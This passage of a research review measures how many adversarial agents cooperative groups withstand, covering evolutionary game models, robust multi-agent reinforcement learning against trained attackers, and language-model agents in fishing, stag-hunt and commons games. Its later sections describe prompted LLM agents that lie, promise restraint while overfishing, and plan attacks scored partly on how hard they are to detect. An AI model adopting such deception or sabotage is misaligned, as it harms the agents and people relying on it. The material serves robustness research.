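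The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how agents imitate each other and on the structure of the network. Cardillo and Masuda did find a tipping point when agents copied others in proportion to payoff, as in the 2012 model. They also found one, at about 25% committed cooperators, in networks where a few agents have very many neighbors. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) reports that, in a well-mixed population, bots that always cooperate help only if agents have a weak tendency to imitate success.

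Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* that a minority of committed cooperators makes it easier for cooperation to start in stag hunts with many players, but lowers the level at which cooperation settles.

### How many committed defectors destroy cooperation

In the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary agents that imitate success end up defecting even when no committed defectors are present. Asking how many adversarial agents a population can withstand therefore makes sense only where cooperation can sustain itself, as in a stag hunt.

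Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, extended the 2012 model to all two-player games with two actions. Their formulas don't depend on which action is called cooperation, so they can also give a threshold for committed defectors. The following figures are again this report's own calculations. Take a stag hunt for pairs, in which two stag hunters get 10 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3. Let m be the number of committed hare hunters per ordinary agent and y the share of ordinary agents that currently hunt hare. At full selection strength, hare hunting spreads whenever

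$$3(1+m)(y+m) > 10\,y(1-y).$$

The left side reflects how often stag hunters copy hare hunters, and the right side how often ordinary hare hunters copy stag hunters.

If committed hare hunters make up 20% of the population, the two sides balance when a quarter of the ordinary agents also hunt hare. The ordinary agents then earn 5.25 on average, compared with 10 if there were no defectors. If the committed share rises to 21%, the left side is larger for every y, so all the ordinary agents end up hunting hare and earn 3.

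An agent that worked out its best action would keep hunting stag until 70% of the population hunted hare. Imitators give up so much earlier because they sometimes copy a less successful agent. With 20% committed hare hunters and everyone else hunting stag, stag hunters earn 8 and hare hunters earn 3, yet an agent that updates still has a 9% chance of copying a hare hunter. At a selection strength of 0.1, these mistakes are more common, and the threshold falls to about 8%. Weak selection also lets a few committed cooperators spread cooperation.

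The stag hunt that Cardillo and Masuda analyze for infinite populations leads to the same conclusion. Its tipping point without committed agents is exactly one half, and swapping the two actions leaves the equations unchanged. It therefore takes as many committed defectors to convert a population of cooperators as committed cooperators to convert a population of defectors. The committed agents must make up about 29% of the whole population when β = 10 and about 7% when β = 1. When β = 100, agents hardly ever copy a less successful agent, and Cardillo and Masuda found no tipping point.

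In a finite population, these thresholds determine how long cooperation lasts. Nakajima and Masuda point out that the committed agents' action always takes over in the end, even if there is only one such agent, because a long enough run of unlikely imitations will eventually occur. Below the threshold, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above it, the wait grows only slightly faster than the number of agents. The same fraction of defectors can therefore end cooperation within a realistic time in a small population but take almost indefinitely to do so in a large one.

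Cooperation also depends on which agents meet. Soumen Majhi's *Cooperation driven by alike interactions in presence of social viscosity* includes both committed cooperators and committed defectors, and makes agents more likely to meet others that act as they do. According to AIP's *Cooperation in the presence of zealots and assortative interaction* (2023), committed defectors always hindered cooperation, but cooperation improved when similar agents met, because cooperators then met fewer defectors. Shela and Arefin, in *Social viscosity with zealots*, compare several mechanisms that support cooperation. When agents reciprocate what others did to them or to third parties, committed defectors lead to a stable mixture of cooperation and defection. When cooperation depends on kinship, competition between groups or network structure, the result can be either coexistence or full defection.

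*From Neural and Social Cooperation to the Global Emergence of Cognition* gives a critical fraction for a different kind of disruptive agent. Its "defectors" are contrarians, which go against the choices of the agents around them. Ordinary agents imitate one another with strength K, and they settle on a common choice only if K is greater than 1. Each contrarian cancels the influence of one ordinary agent, so a share p of contrarians reduces the effective strength to K(1 − 2p). The population loses its common choice once p reaches ½(1 − 1/K), which is 26.2% for K = 2.1. The model has no payoffs at this stage, so this threshold applies to agreement, not welfare.

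Purely destructive agents can revive cooperation for a while. *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) adds "jokers" to a public goods game. A joker takes no share of the public good, always earns 0 and inflicts damage d on the rest of its group. Suppose groups have five members and each contribution costs 1 and produces 3. Defectors exploit cooperators and spread. Once nobody contributes, defectors receive only damage from the jokers, so their payoffs are negative and jokers replace them. A lone cooperator among four jokers then earns 3 − 1 − 4d, which is positive if d is below 0.5, so cooperators return and the cycle begins again.

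Ordinary imitation can eliminate jokers, but not committed agents. The benefit is also temporary, because cooperators are common for only a short part of each cycle. If d is above 0.5, a lone cooperator earns less than the jokers around it, and the population ends up all jokers.

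## Experiments with trained reinforcement-learning teams

In a population model, the modeler writes down the payoffs and the rule by which agents change their behavior, so the breaking point follows by calculation. Nobody can calculate it this way for a team whose members learned their behavior by trial and error. Researchers measure it instead, usually in four steps:

1. They train a team on a shared reward until it does its task well, then freeze its policies.
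2. They give an attacker control of one member's actions for a whole episode.
3. They train the attacker by reinforcement learning to make the team's reward as low as possible.
4. They compare the team's reward with and without the attacker, and repeat the test with each of the other members under attack.

Freezing the team makes the third step an ordinary learning problem, because the attacker can treat its unchanging teammates as part of its environment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that such an attacker always has a most harmful policy, although training may not find it.

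Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, tested teams in StarCraft, a video game in which each agent controls one unit in a battle. A five-agent team trained with a standard algorithm, MAPPO, won 96% of its battles, but it won none when an attacker controlled one member. One Byzantine agent in five is within the classical limit, but that limit is for reaching agreement. These agents have to win a battle with four units while the fifth does whatever hurts them most.

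### Teams that learn whom to distrust

Some early defenses trained each agent as if all its teammates might be hostile. This made agents too cautious, since an attacker rarely controls every teammate. In a 2024 ICLR paper, Li and colleagues instead had each agent work out during the episode which teammate was hostile. Newer methods have outperformed theirs, but the idea remains in use.

They describe the problem as a *Bayesian game*, in which players have hidden types. Before each episode, each agent is randomly assigned a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversarial, which it keeps for the whole episode. At most one agent is adversarial. Agents cannot see one another's types, so they start with a *prior*, the probability of each possible assignment of types before the episode starts, and update it as they watch one another.

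Suppose an agent has three teammates, A, B and C, and considers four cases equally likely: all three are honest, only A is adversarial, only B is, or only C is. A then fails to help collect a heavy piece of food. If honest agents fail to help 10% of the time and adversarial ones 70%, the probability that A is adversarial rises from 25% to 70%. A second failure raises it to 94%. Suppose also that relying on A earns a reward of 10 if A is honest and 0 if it isn't, while foraging alone earns 4. Relying on A is the better choice at first, with an expected reward of 7.5, but after one failure its expected reward drops to 3.

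Li and colleagues compare two kinds of equilibrium. Write θ for the agents' types, H for the history an agent has seen, π for the team's policy, π̂ for the attacker's policy and V_θ for the team's expected total reward. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the team's policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big],$$

so it does best on average over the prior. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, the updated beliefs p(θ | H) replace the prior p(θ), so each agent does best given what it has seen so far. In both cases, the attacker responds as harmfully as it can.

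Both equilibria exist if the game is finite, but the policies may have to be randomized. Li and colleagues also proved that the ex interim policy eventually does at least as well as the ex ante one, because the beliefs converge to the true types. That guarantee applies only as time goes to infinity, and a team may lose a battle long before the beliefs converge.

Exact updating would require each agent to know its teammates' policies, which it doesn't once the team is deployed. Li and colleagues therefore train a *belief network* to estimate the probabilities from the agent's own history. Training repeats the following steps:

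1. Chance picks the types, and the attacker plays the adversarial agent, if there is one.
2. The belief network adjusts its estimates toward the true types, which are available during training.
3. A critic estimates future reward from the situation and the beliefs.
4. The honest agents adjust their policies to raise that reward, and the attacker adjusts its policy to lower it.

The attacker learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against a response close to the most harmful one. The proof that this process converges relies on restrictive assumptions, as do the convergence theorems for learning from unreliable reports.

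Li and colleagues tested four-agent teams in a foraging game and a StarCraft battle, each with one attacker. Under attack, teams trained with their method earned close to the maximum possible reward, about as much as teams that knew who the adversary was. Without an attacker, they did about as well as teams trained with MAPPO. Li and colleagues also tried milder disturbances, such as random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other teams. Averaged over all the disturbances, their method outperformed the alternatives by 5.9% in foraging and 25% in StarCraft.

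The StarCraft result depends on the team having a spare member. The team starts with four units against three, so losing one leaves the sides even in number. The same method might fail in a battle that needs all four units.

In teams trained with other methods, the attacker did much of its damage by exploiting teamwork. In one battle, it walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, which left a single agent facing three enemies. In another, it advanced as if to help, and two wounded teammates retreated to lure the enemy into a chase, leaving a weaker ally exposed. Agents that ignored their teammates would not have fallen for either move. Fujimoto and Pedersen had similarly argued in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) that methods that help agents learn to cooperate can also give attackers new weaknesses to exploit.

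### One compromised member, many possible attacks

Kazari and Dán kept the beliefs but changed the attackers the team trains against. A real intruder may not be trying to minimize the team's reward, and a team trained only against the most harmful attacker may respond badly to a different one. Such training can also get stuck on an attack that is harmful but far from the worst.

Their method, BATPAL, sorts attacks by *severity*. Let V_max be the reward of an ordinary team without an attacker, V its reward under a particular attack, and V_min the lowest reward that any attacker could force on it by controlling the same member. Then

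$$\text{severity}=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

An attack's severity is the team's loss divided by its loss under the worst attack. If the team normally earns 20 and the worst attack leaves it with 4, an attack that leaves it with 16 has a severity of 0.25, and one that leaves it with 10 has a severity of about 0.63. Kazari and Dán divide this scale into four levels and train attackers at each. The honest agents learn to estimate who the attacker is and how severe its attack is.

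The table shows how often five-agent teams won one StarCraft battle when one member was compromised. The last column is for a team that had trained against that particular attack and knew which attack it faced.

| Attack | Ordinary team (MAPPO) | Li and colleagues | BATPAL | Team that knows the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Trained only to lower the team's reward | 0% | 35% | 72% | 75% |
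| Trained to lower it while behaving almost normally | 38% | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| Trained against Li and colleagues' method | 0% | 20% | 38% | 65% |
| Most severe attack from BATPAL's own training | 0% | 7% | 70% | 73% |

The adversarial fraction is 20% in every row except the first, yet the win rate ranges from 0% to 90%. The fraction is therefore of little use for predicting the win rate unless one also knows how the attacker and the team were trained.

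An attacker trained against a particular team also isn't necessarily the one that harms it most. The team that used Li and colleagues' method won 20% of its battles against an attacker trained to beat that method, but only 7% against one developed for BATPAL. Because a better attacker might do more damage than the one tested, these experiments can show that a team fails at some adversarial fraction, but they can't show that a team is safe at that fraction.

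The last column separates losses caused by the attack itself from losses caused by not knowing the attack. Against the attacker that only tried to lower the reward, even the team that knew the attack lost a quarter of its battles, and not knowing it lowered BATPAL's win rate by only three percentage points. Against the attacker trained to beat Li and colleagues' method, not knowing the attack lowered BATPAL's win rate by 27 points.

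Removing the agents' beliefs cut BATPAL's win rate against the reward-lowering attacker from 72% to 33%. Giving the agents the correct answers instead of estimates resulted in a win rate of only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the correct answers identify the attack's severity but not what the attacker does, so they don't prepare the team for an unfamiliar attack of the same severity.

Protection can also reduce performance when nobody attacks. In a five-agent foraging game without an attacker, the team using Li and colleagues' method earned about 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary team and 0.74 for BATPAL. Li and colleagues had found no such loss in their own, smaller tests.

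### Failures at the worst moment

In all these tests, the attacker controls the same agent for a whole episode. Many real failures are brief, and the harm they do depends on when they happen. For example, a car that stalls in a busy intersection causes more trouble than one that stalls on an empty road.

Mguni and colleagues designed their training method, MARTA, for such failures. During training, a component called the *Switcher* observes the team and at each step either leaves it alone or makes one agent fail. When an agent fails, a second component, the *Adversary*, chooses its action. The Switcher gains whatever the team loses, minus a penalty c for every failure. If c is 2, the Switcher gains by triggering a failure that lowers the team's reward by 5, but not one that lowers it by 1.

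When the penalty c is close to zero, failures happen constantly and the team becomes too cautious. A higher penalty confines failures to the moments when they do the most harm. In a traffic game, the Switcher learned to cause most failures at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave. When Mguni and colleagues replaced it with a random trigger, the resulting team did much worse.

In the tests, one agent fails at each step with probability p. With p = 0.2, MARTA raised the reward of a standard algorithm by 115% in a three-agent StarCraft battle, 25% in a five-agent battle and 9% in an eight-agent battle. One failure probably matters more in a small team, but the battles also differ in other ways. Each average comes from only three training runs. The largest gain, 117%, is especially imprecise because the unprotected team it is measured against had an average reward of 2.57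 with a standard deviation of 3.14.

These figures compare protected and unprotected teams while both suffer failures, so they don't show how much reward either team lost compared with a team without failures. The share of actions affected is also smaller than the share of agents that fail. One failing agent in three is 33% of the team, but if it fails in only 20% of steps, the failures affect 6.7% of the team's actions.

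MARTA did about as well as Li and colleagues' method when the same agent kept failing, and better in all four games when the failure could move to a different agent at any step. Li and colleagues train their agents to identify one agent that stays faulty, so they probably misidentify the faulty agent when the failure moves.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two properties that other papers often treat as one. *Robustness* is the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues, and *resilience* is the reward it earns after the disturbance stops, starting from the state the disturbance left it in.

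Suppose a saboteur overfishes the 100-ton lake for a few months and then leaves. If 20 tons of fish remain, the honest fishers can let the stock recover, but if only 4 tons remain, no policy can bring it back. Robustness measures the honest fishers' catch while the saboteur is there, and resilience measures it afterward.

The study reports 82,620 experiments, with 27 evaluations for each of 3,060 trained teams. The tasks include manipulating objects with robot hands, flying drones, controlling traffic signals and regulating voltage in a power grid. The disturbances affected the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. To disturb actions, the researchers mixed in a random or hostile policy, with a weight of 20% when they targeted a single agent and 10% when they targeted every agent.

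Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better in normal conditions tended to be more robust and resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances became more damaging, so a team's normal performance is a poor predictor of its performance under a severe attack.

Robustness to a small disturbance of every agent also didn't carry over to a larger disturbance of one agent. This is a problem for any threshold stated as a share of disturbed actions. In a team of ten, replacing all of one agent's actions affects as many actions as replacing 10% of every agent's actions, but a team may withstand one and not the other.

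In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Some common practices did harm. For example, having all agents share one neural network often made teams less robust, although it helped in StarCraft. When one method appears to tolerate more attackers than another, part of the difference may come from how carefully the researchers tuned each one.

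### Welfare as more agents defect

Guo and colleagues studied social dilemmas, where honest members have a reason to defect, unlike in teams where everyone receives the same reward. They took cooperators from teams trained on a shared reward and defectors from teams trained on individual rewards, then mixed them in groups ranging from no defectors to all defectors. They averaged the rewards over 30 episodes.

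The results are plotted in *Schelling diagrams*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One line shows what an agent earns if it cooperates, and another shows what it earns if it defects. A dotted line shows the average earnings of all agents, including the defectors.

The limits on defectors in Harvest: Open and Clean Up, each with seven agents, fall on either side of one third of the group. In Harvest: Open, a single defector (14% of the group) does severe harm. Clean Up needs three cooperators, so the group can have up to four defectors (57%) before the apples stop entirely, although welfare may fall well before that.

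In Harvest: Open, a picked apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.5% if two remain, 0.1% if one remains and zero if none do. A defector that takes all but one apple in a patch therefore cuts the chance of regrowth by a factor of 25. The cooperators add to their own losses because they have learned to leave plenty of apples in each patch and tend to stop picking when a defector has left few.

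How much a group can lose also depends on what its members can earn alone. In Coop Mining, two to four agents who mine gold together each receive a reward of 8, while an agent who mines iron alone receives 1. Teams trained on individual rewards there earned 61% as much as teams trained on a shared reward, compared with only 16% in Harvest: Open.

The diagrams also show whether one agent's defection gives others a reason to defect. Harvest: Open has what Guo and colleagues call *fear*, meaning that an agent does better by cooperating if everyone else cooperates, but better by defecting if some others defect. One defector can therefore lead selfish agents to defect too. Clean Up has *greed*, meaning that an agent does better by defecting once enough others are cooperating. Selfish agents therefore have more reason to keep cleaning when few others do, but learning agents don't necessarily discover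 this, and teams trained on individual rewards earned nothing in Clean Up.

Because the policies in these tests are frozen, the diagrams leave out any such spread of defection. They also cover only defectors that collect apples for themselves. The same number of agents trained to ruin the harvest could do more damage.

### From one adversary to many

The table lists the fractions of adversarial agents in these experiments. For Kazari and Dán, it covers the attacker trained only to lower the team's reward. Their navigation rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

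| Study | Task | Agents | Adversaries | Adversarial fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazari and Dán | Navigation | 3 | 1 | 33% | Reward fell from −48 to −114 (ordinary team) and from −47 to −74 (BATPAL) |
| Kazari and Dán | Foraging | 5 | 1 | 20% | Reward fell from 0.73 to 0.48 (ordinary) and from 0.74 to 0.52 (BATPAL) |
| Kazari and Dán | StarCraft | 5 | 1 | 20% | Win rate fell from 96% to 0% (ordinary) and from 98% to 72% (BATPAL) |
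| Kazari and Dán | StarCraft | 10 | 1 | 10% | Win rate fell from 100% to 46% (ordinary) and from 100% to 89% (BATPAL) |
| Li and colleagues (2023) | Foraging, StarCraft | 4 | 1 | 25% | Reward stayed close to the maximum possible under attack |
| Mguni and colleagues | Traffic, foraging, pursuit, StarCraft | 3 to 8 | 1 at a time, for part of the episode | 13% to 33% (2% to 13% of actions) | MARTA earned 3% to 117% more than unprotected teams |
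| Guo and colleagues | Harvest: Open | 7 | 1 | 14% | Severe loss for the other agents |
| Guo and colleagues | Clean Up | 7 | 5 | 71% | No apples grow |

Only Guo and colleagues vary the number of adversaries while keeping the task the same. In the other studies, the adversarial fraction changes only when the team size does, and the task changes too. The ordinary StarCraft team did better with one attacker among ten agents than with one among five, as expected, but the two battles also involve different units. These results are not enough to plot welfare against the adversarial fraction or to tell whether welfare would drop suddenly at some point.

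*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) describes defenders as facing an unknown proportion of adversaries. Both Li and colleagues and Kazari and Dán give their teams an easier problem, with at most one adversary in training and in tests. An agent that has learned to expect at most one adversary may stop suspecting the other agents after finding one, which would be a mistake if there were two.

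BATPAL's definitions extend easily to several attackers, and Li and colleagues call the extension straightforward, but the number of cases grows quickly. With at most one attacker among ten agents and four levels of severity, BATPAL has to distinguish 41 cases, including the one with no attacker. With up to three attackers, each at its own level, there would be 8,441. A belief network doesn't have to list them all, but the team has to train against enough of them to respond well to the rest.

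Sun and Wang point to another method that allows several attackers, but its designers have to set a maximum number in advance. Agreement protocols have the same limitation, since their guarantees no longer hold once the number of Byzantine agents exceeds f. But these protocols are proven to withstand any attack by up to f agents, while a trained team has only been tested against the attacks its designers thought to try.

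The attacks in these tests also begin after training has ended. According to *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even one adversarial agent can destabilize learning during training. A population that keeps learning could do worse than a team of the same size that has stopped learning, because an attacker could gradually teach the honest agents bad habits. It could also do better if the honest agents learned to work around the attacker or, as in some experiments with reputation, to choose other partners.

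## Experiments with language-model agents in social dilemmas

Language-model agents can respond during a game to a defector they have never met. They may limit the harm it does, but they may also overreact or fail to react, and suffer larger losses than the defector alone would have caused.

### Groups that fail without an adversary

Early language models often failed to cooperate even in groups without adversarial agents. In 2024 Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with groups of five agents, all using the same model. They tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute. Most models exhausted the resource within two months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Lack of foresight was part of the problem, since no model choosing alone picked a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. Overuse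 rose by 22% when the researchers switched off messages between agents.

In the runs by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, groups of agents using later models, either GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5-mini, never depleted the lake unless one member was working against the group. But newer models still fail when the resource is scarcer.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told each of four identical agents to keep its own electricity running. Each agent produces less energy than it uses, and together they need 11 kWh per round from a shared reserve. The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. The agents can't talk to each other, and they see the level of the reserve but not who drew from it. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the half-full mark, averaged over 24 rounds. 0 means it never fell below that mark, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

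| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the slowest rate, the reserve ran dry or nearly dry in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their flexible demand or sharing more of their daytime surplus, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed a policy that would have kept the reserve healthy at every rate in the table. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. In their calculations, purely self-interested agents also preserve the reserve if they value each round at 95% of the one before, though at 90% they drain it about as far as the language models did. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help GPT or Grok.

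All these agents were honest, so the groups that ran down their reserve had no tolerance left to measure.

### One overfisher in four

Kulshreshtha and colleagues use a more elaborate attacker than most studies do. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafts five plans for the uncooperative agent, each covering a year, and discards any that break the rules of the lake. It scores the rest on how much they would earn, how persuasive they are, how hard they would be to detect and how well they fit the intended behavior. It then revises the highest-scoring plan every month as the other agents react. Human annotators recognized the intended behavior in 29 of 30 runs.

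The table compares groups of four with and without this agent. The figures with it are averages over six kinds of behavior.

| Model | Months the lake lasted (without, with) | Runs that lasted all 12 months (without, with) | Tons per agent (without, with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0, 6.0 | 100%, 20% | 120, 55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0, 5.2 | 100%, 0% | 120, 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0, 3.5 | 80%, 0% | 58, 33 |
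| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0, 2.0 | 20%, 0% | 51, 23 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7, 4.6 | 33%, 20% | 62, 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0, 1.0 | 0%, 0% | 20, 20 |

Collapse typically came within one to seven months, but only the runs with the two GPT models clearly isolate the overfisher's effect. Mistral 7B emptied the lake in the first month with or without the overfisher, so the overfisher could not make the outcome worse. With the other three models, the lake collapsed in some or most runs even without the overfisher.

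The type of adversary also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. Agents that openly took as much as they could, or rushed to take it first, ended the fishing soonest. Threats and panic buying took longer, and a liar that promised restraint while overfishing took longer still. The lake lasted longest with a "punisher", which behaves well until another agent breaks its rule. In one plan, the punisher takes at most 8 tons a month until another agent exceeds 8, and then takes 40 a month from then on. If the other three agents take 10 tons each, a full lake is empty in the second month of punishment.

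An uncooperative agent did much more damage when it planned carefully. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combine survival, catch, equality and overuse into a health score that is 100 for a fully cooperative group. With one uncooperative agent in four, the score fell to about 51 when that agent used a single unchecked plan and to 16 when it used the full planning procedure.

Piatti and colleagues tested a milder intruder. Four GPT-4o agents fished for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch roughly halved. In one run, the newcomer took a large first catch but cut back after the others objected. Conversation can persuade a greedy agent to take less, but an agent that plans to ruin the lake will use conversation to hide its intent.

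### What a margin is worth

The cooperative GPT groups caught 120 tons per agent in a year, or 10 a month. Each group caught 40 tons a month in total, 10 less than a full lake can replace, so one agent could have doubled its catch to 20 tons without shrinking the stock.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues include a greedy agent's plan to catch 25 tons. If it did so every month and the others stayed at 10 tons each, the stock at the start of each month would fall from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth month's catch would exhaust it. Runs with a greedy agent generally ended even sooner, which suggests that the agent took more than 25 tons or that the others raised their catches too. The honest agents could have sustained the stock despite a steady 25-ton catch by cutting their own catches from 10 tons each to 8.3, but most groups didn't.

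*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that one agent contributing slightly less than the others can make a cooperative group fail. Six agents each start with 40 units and may pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever they have kept. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents nearly always paid 2 units every round, so their groups finished on exactly 120 and never missed the target. Qwen3-235B tends to pay 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

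The Qwen agent was not adversarial, and it usually left the pool only 2 units short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 still reached the target with a Qwen agent among them, because their members contributed about 21 units each instead of 20. Groups of Grok 4.20 did too, but their members contributed about 35 units each and had little left. In games without a Qwen agent, the expected payoff averaged 20.0 units for Gemini, 18.9 for Claude and 5.0 for Grok. Claude agents therefore gave up about one unit each, which was enough to make up for one unreliable member in six.

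### A deceiver in the stag hunt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* uses a four-player stag hunt in which one hare hunter ruins the hunt for everyone else, so the group has no margin for defection. Each agent broadcasts a single word before choosing. A game lasts five rounds, and each row of the table covers 20 games. The deceiver is a fixed script that always broadcasts "stag". The players are four different models, except where the script replaces them.

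| Deceivers among four agents | Rounds in which all four hunt stag | Honest agents' choices that were stag | Honest agents' payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 89% | 8.0 |
| 1, hunting hare half the time | 12% | 61% | 2.4 |
| 1, always hunting hare | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2, always hunting hare | 0% | 43% | 1.7 |

The rules guarantee the drop from 77% to 0%, whatever the other three do, so the informative result is how the honest agents reacted. A hare hunter always earns 3, so the deceiver can be blamed for the fall in honest agents' earnings from 8.0 to 3. The rest of the fall, to 1.5, came from honest agents that kept hunting a stag they could not catch. Honest agents earned slightly more with two deceivers than with one because more of them gave up on the stag.

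An agreement protocol can tolerate one Byzantine agent in four, but the most it could have done for these three agents is get them all to hunt hare and earn 3 each.

The honest agents noticed the betrayal quickly, and many changed course after one round.

| Honest agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deceiver | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
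| One, half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One, always | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The models differed in ways the averages don't show. After the first betrayal, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral always switched to hunting hare for the rest of the game. Llama 3.3 did so in only 3 of 13 games and Qwen 2.5 in 2 of 15. The models that switched earned 2.42 per round, while those that kept hunting stag earned 0.45. In one game, after four failed hunts, Qwen still interpreted the others' friendly words as a sign of growing trust and hunted stag again.

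*Byzantine Cheap Talk* calls this loss an "alignment tax" on cooperative models, but notes that the experiment can't establish whether training, model size or something else causes the difference. The trait may also vary with group size. In groups of four, GPT-4o always switched permanently, and often hunted hare before anyone had betrayed it. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently in fewer than half of its games.

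Persistence can also be the right choice. Against the half-time deceiver, three honest agents that kept hunting stag would catch it every other round and average 5, compared with 3 from hare. An agent should keep trying as long as it sees more than a 60% chance that both other honest agents will too. In practice, all three hunted stag in only about a quarter of the rounds in which the deceiver did. They averaged 2.4, less than if they had all persisted or all given up. Quitting after one betrayal was the right choice against a permanent deceiver, but against the half-time deceiver it helped end cooperation that was still worthwhile.

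Suspicion can end cooperation even when no agent is deceiving the others. When the researchers told agents that they could see only their two neighbors' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 100% when the researchers hid the same messages without telling them. The wording probably accounts for some of this gap, because the prompt that disclosed the restriction also asked the agents whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt also left out the number of players.

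### When the total hides the loss

An adversary can raise a group's total payoff while lowering the payoffs of its honest members. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of the model Gemma 3 choose each round between picking apples and cleaning up waste. Pickers share the apples, and two cleaners per round are enough to keep up with the waste. The researchers told some agents to be benevolent and some to deceive the others for their own benefit, and left the rest neutral.

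| Group | Messages allowed | Each deceiver's payoff | Each honest agent's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent, one neutral | yes | n/a | 2.17 (average) | 8.67 |
| Three benevolent, one neutral | no | n/a | 2.30 (average) | 9.19 |
| Three benevolent, one deceiver | yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Three benevolent, one deceiver | no | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| One benevolent, three deceivers | yes | 3.32 | 0.79 | 10.75 |
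| One benevolent, three deceivers | no | 2.64 | 1.86 | 9.78 |

The group can withstand three in four agents being deceivers if the measure is total earnings, which are higher than when every agent is honest. This is because honest groups clean too much and leave apples unpicked, and deceivers pick them. But even one deceiver reduces what honest agents earn, by about 36% when agents can talk and by only 7% when they can't.

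Messages make the difference because the deceiver uses them to hide its free-riding. It had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it picked apples. The honest agents responded to the messages by cleaning more often, in 71% to 78% of rounds instead of 62% to 63%. The same model did punish deceivers in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player there can stop cooperating with a particular partner, whereas no agent can keep a deceiver away from shared apples.

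### Selfish strategies in groups of up to 256

Testing with one adversary in four gives only one point on the curve of welfare against the adversarial fraction. Willis and colleagues measured the whole curve for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They could run such large groups because each language model writes a strategy once, as a short program, instead of choosing every move. The programs then play 20 rounds.

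Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" programs per game from prompts with words such as "altruistic", and 512 "selfish" programs from prompts with words such as "opportunistic". Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model in every proportion, drew 200 groups for each mixture, and scored welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

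A selfish program cooperates whenever its rules indicate that cooperation will raise its payoff, so it is neither a Byzantine agent nor a committed defector. Tested against every possible history of a short public goods game, the selfish programs cooperated 8% to 14% of the time, and in the collective-risk game 19% to 24%. The collective programs cooperated only 39% to 68% of the time in the public goods game. A group with 60% selfish programs is therefore very different from a group with 60% adversaries.

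In the public goods game, welfare dropped sharply for Claude and GPT when the share of collective agents fell to around 40%. Two of GPT's most typical programs show how such a drop happens. The collective program starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. The selfish program starts by defecting, cooperates after two rounds in which at least half of the others cooperated, and defects again in the last round.

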